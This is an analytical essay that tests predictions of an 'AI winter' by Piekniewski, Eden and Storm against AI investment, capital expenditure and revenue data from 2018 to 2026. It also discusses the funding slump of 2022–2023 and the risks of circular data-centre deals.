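The newsletter article *Tough Economy Hits AI Startups* (2022) reports that AI startups raised $48.2 billion in the first half of 2022 and were still on course to beat their 2020 total. But exits, the listings and takeovers through which early investors get their money back, fell 81%, to $27 billion from $144.2 billion a year earlier. The analysts whose figures the article uses refused to call this an AI winter and expected investment to double by 2025.

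This was close to the lack of buyers that Piekniewski had expected at the end of the bubble. But seed financing, his early indicator, moved in the opposite direction. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) counts 1,812 AI companies that received their first funding in 2023, 41% more than in 2022. By 2025 the number had risen to 3,499.

Interest rates explain most of the fall better than disappointment with AI does. By Crunchbase's count, venture funding for all startups fell 58%, from about $680 billion in 2021 to $285 billion in 2023. Private investment in AI fell 28%. If investors had been losing faith in AI in particular, its share of the total should have shrunk, but it grew.

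The average does not show a large shift within AI towards generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Private investment in generative AI rose almost ninefold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, as investors reacted to ChatGPT. Investment in all other kinds of AI fell by about 30% that year and, on the figures then available, was as much as 47% below the total for 2021. Funding came close to collapsing for the businesses that people had in mind in 2018, such as image recognition and self-driving cars.

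The fall was also uneven across countries. Private investment rose by 22% in the United States in 2023 but fell by 44% in China, where founders looking for private money might well have thought that a winter had begun. Quid's data understate Chinese spending because they omit government funds that put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023.

### Did investment fall by half?

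Grunewald's test requires a fall of 50% from the peak. In 2023, total corporate investment was 44% below its 2021 peak, and private investment was 28% below. Neither fell far enough to meet the test as ordinarily read.

The total came very close, though, and prices rose by about 12% between 2021 and 2023. After adjusting for American consumer prices, as Our World in Data does, the $201 billion of 2023 was worth about $179 billion in 2021 dollars, which is 50.4% below the peak. Grunewald did not say whether to adjust for inflation, so someone who does can claim that AI investment met the test in 2023, the year Grunewald proposed it and gave it a 5% chance by 2030.

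Long-term comparisons of money should usually allow for inflation. Even with that adjustment, total corporate investment is a poor measure of the money available for AI work. More than half of its fall was in mergers and acquisitions. When one company buys another, the price goes to the previous shareholders, and the engineers may keep the same budget. Private investment, which pays for salaries and computing, fell by 36% after adjusting for inflation.

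The combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and several smaller firms rose from $157 billion in 2021 to $173 billion in 2023. Not all of this was for AI. Amazon's figure, for example, includes warehouses. Adding this spending to the investment total reduces the fall to 28%, or 36% after inflation.

The years 2022 and 2023 did not resemble a winter in any other respect. Interest in AI rose sharply after ChatGPT, and private investment passed its old peak in 2024, or in 2025 after adjusting for inflation. A fair description is that AI had a severe funding slump, mostly for reasons outside AI, and that by one defensible calculation the slump barely reached the threshold. It began about four years after Piekniewski's post, and disappointment with self-driving cars was at most a minor cause.

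### The halving rule

Piekniewski's rule was that each self-driving death would halve the number of willing investors, and he said the same of every AI startup that quietly closed. After *k* deaths and closures, the share of investors left would be

(1/2)ᵏ

Three deaths would leave one in eight. He listed three robot makers that had closed by May 2019, and those closures alone should have had the same effect. He also counted at least four deaths involving Tesla's Autopilot by then, although Autopilot was a driver aid and some of the deaths came before he stated the rule.

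There are no good figures for how many venture capitalists were "likely to invest", but the number of American AI companies that raised money rose by 6% in 2019. If only an eighth of the investors had remained, each would have had to back more than eight times as many companies as before, which did not happen. The rule also soon gives implausible results when applied to startups, because most eventually fail and twelve closures would reduce 4,000 investors to one.

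He can't have meant these numbers literally. A more reasonable version is that deaths and failures would frighten investors away from self-driving cars, and that cars were important enough for AI investment as a whole to fall too. The first part was partly true after 2021, but the second depends on how much AI investment went into cars. SoftBank and Honda promised Cruise $5 billion in 2018, equivalent to 12% of that year's private investment in AI. That is a lot for one company, and it makes "focal point" a fair description, but the whole industry would have needed several times as much to account for half of AI investment. By 2023 self-driving vehicles attracted only $2.7 billion, less than 3% of the total. If every remaining investor had left that year, the change would have been smaller than Quid's usual revisions.

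### Data centres and revenue in 2025 and 2026

Private investment in AI reached $345 billion in 2025, eight times the level of 2018. The money had also become very concentrated. Investors made 5,505 investments that year, and one of them, the $40 billion OpenAI raised in March, accounted for about 12% of the total. American companies received 83% of the total. If a few large investors changed their minds, investment could fall much faster than it could have in 2018.

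Technology companies were spending even more on their own equipment. *Russell's Teapot* (Storm, 2026) reproduces Morgan Stanley figures that add up to $462 billion of capital expenditure in 2025, with an estimate of $811 billion for 2026. Stanford HAI puts Google's 2025 spending at more than $150 billion, while Storm puts it at $91 billion. The lower figure is probably right, because Alphabet had told investors to expect between $91 billion and $93 billion.

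Revenue has also grown quickly. In 2019 OpenAI had no revenue and no plan for earning any. In early 2026 its annualized revenue (the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve, which is the figure AI companies usually quote) was about $25 billion, and Anthropic's was about $19 billion, according to Stanford HAI. By Todd's count, the two companies had reached a combined $100 billion by July.

That is still small compared with the spending. If the equipment bought in 2026 lasts five years, it will cost about $160 billion a year, excluding electricity and staff, and equipment bought in other years adds to that. The comparison is rough, because the same data centres also run search engines, advertising and ordinary cloud services. But AI companies will need several more years of very fast growth to justify what others are building for them. Computing is their main expense. OpenAI spent $16.3 billion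 on it in 2025 and Anthropic spent $6.8 billion.

Piekniewski's argument that investors judge returns against what they have put in is therefore more relevant in 2026 than it was in 2018, when the sums were small enough for Google or Microsoft to lose without much trouble.

### Eden's forecast of 2023

People have continued to predict a winter. In early 2023, William Eden forecast one in a long series of tweets. He thought AI systems were too unreliable for valuable work, because raising accuracy from 99% to 99.99% is far harder than reaching 99%. He expected hardware to allow perhaps a hundredfold more computing power, which he considered too little for a transformation. He also expected the products to make little money, because a ChatGPT query cost perhaps three to five times as much as a Google search, which left no room for profit in a business with thin margins.

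Grunewald gave the 5% estimate as part of a reply to this. Grunewald argued that people notice the newest abilities, which are always unreliable, and take for granted the older ones that have become reliable. Grunewald also argued that the computing power a dollar buys was doubling about every two years, so better chips alone would close a three- to fivefold cost gap in three to six years. Grunewald expected chatbots to become profitable within a year or two.

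Eden was wrong about how much AI would improve, as the mathematical results of 2026 show, and about how much customers would pay. OpenAI had reportedly expected revenue of $1 billion in 2024, and by early 2026 it was earning that much about every two weeks. Grunewald was too optimistic about profit. Query costs fell, but the companies spent much more than they saved on larger models and longer answers. A chatbot query may well earn more than it costs even while the company loses billions.

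### Storm's warning of April 2026

Servaas Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, made a much fuller case in April 2026. Storm saw four signs that the AI bubble was near its end: AI companies were running short of cash, Chinese rivals were starting a price war, lenders to data centres and software firms were in difficulty, and tariffs and the war in Iran were pushing up energy prices and interest rates. Even without these problems, Storm expected the boom to fail because AI would raise productivity too little to pay for it.

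Storm thought OpenAI might run short of cash in 2026 and would not get through 2027 without more funding. The company ended 2025 with about $17.5 billion and raised $110 billion in February 2026, though $35 billion of that depended on OpenAI going public by the end of the year or achieving artificial general intelligence. It expected to spend $218 billion more than it took in from 2026 to 2029, so it needed at least another $90 billion.

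The obvious reply is faster growth, since OpenAI and Anthropic more than doubled their combined annualized revenue in the few months after Storm's figures. Storm also made Anthropic's sales look weaker than they were by pointing out that it had earned little more than $5 billion in its whole history. That total is low mainly because the growth was so recent. A company whose sales grow tenfold every year will always have earned less over its lifetime than half of its current annualized revenue. But revenue growth doesn't settle the question, because computing costs grow with it, and neither company has shown that it can stop spending on new models without losing customers to a rival.

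Storm's point about circular deals is harder to answer. Amazon put up to $50 billion into OpenAI, and OpenAI agreed to spend $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services. Amazon's money comes back as sales, which make its own business look stronger. Piekniewski had relayed the same suspicion about Microsoft's much smaller investment in 2019. The data centres in such a deal are real and in use, but the supplier and the customer could fail together. If OpenAI could not pay, Amazon would lose a large customer and the value of its stake in OpenAI at the same time, and record investment totals would prove to be weaker evidence of independent confidence than they had seemed.

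Storm cites a survey of 6,000 firms in which about 80% of those using generative AI had seen no measurable effect on employment or output per worker in three years. Stanford HAI lists studies that found productivity gains of 14% to 15% in customer support and 26% in software development. These findings could both be right, because if a tenth of a firm's work becomes 20% more productive, the whole firm gains only about 2%, which is hard to detect among a year's other changes. Stanford HAI also cites an estimate that Americans get $172 billion a year of value from generative AI beyond what they pay for it. This supports the view that the products are useful, but AI companies can't repay lenders with value that users receive free.

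Storm's weakest argument is that language models are pattern matchers that cannot reason, which the mathematical proofs of that autumn contradict. An investor could accept all of those proofs and still share Storm's doubts about the finances. Only about a third of the data centres companies had announced in the United States were under construction, and a price war would make AI cheaper for customers while ruining some of the firms that sell it.

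### What a later crash would show

If investment in AI collapsed in 2027 or 2028, many people would say that the sceptics of 2018 had been right but early. How much credit the sceptics deserved would depend on why investment fell and by how much.

If total corporate investment fell by half from its 2025 level, it would be $291 billion, more than three and a half times its 2018 level. It would have to fall by 86% to return to its level when Piekniewski called it excessive. That could happen, but the forecast of a winter "perhaps sooner rather than later" would still have been wrong about at least nine years in which investors who chose well made a great deal of money.

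A crash after disappointing profits would support one part of his reasoning, that useful products don't protect an industry whose investors expect far more than it can earn. It would also be evidence against the view that real revenue made a winter impossible. But a crash caused by higher interest rates or a war would provide little evidence even on this point, just as the slump of 2022 and 2023 did.

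A crash now could not show that deep learning had reached a technical limit in 2018, because the later results would still stand. It would not support the argument about self-driving cars either. The bubble Storm describes consists of data centres, loans and the valuations of language model companies, hardly any of which existed when Piekniewski wrote. Its collapse would have a different cause from the one he predicted, so it would not prove him right.
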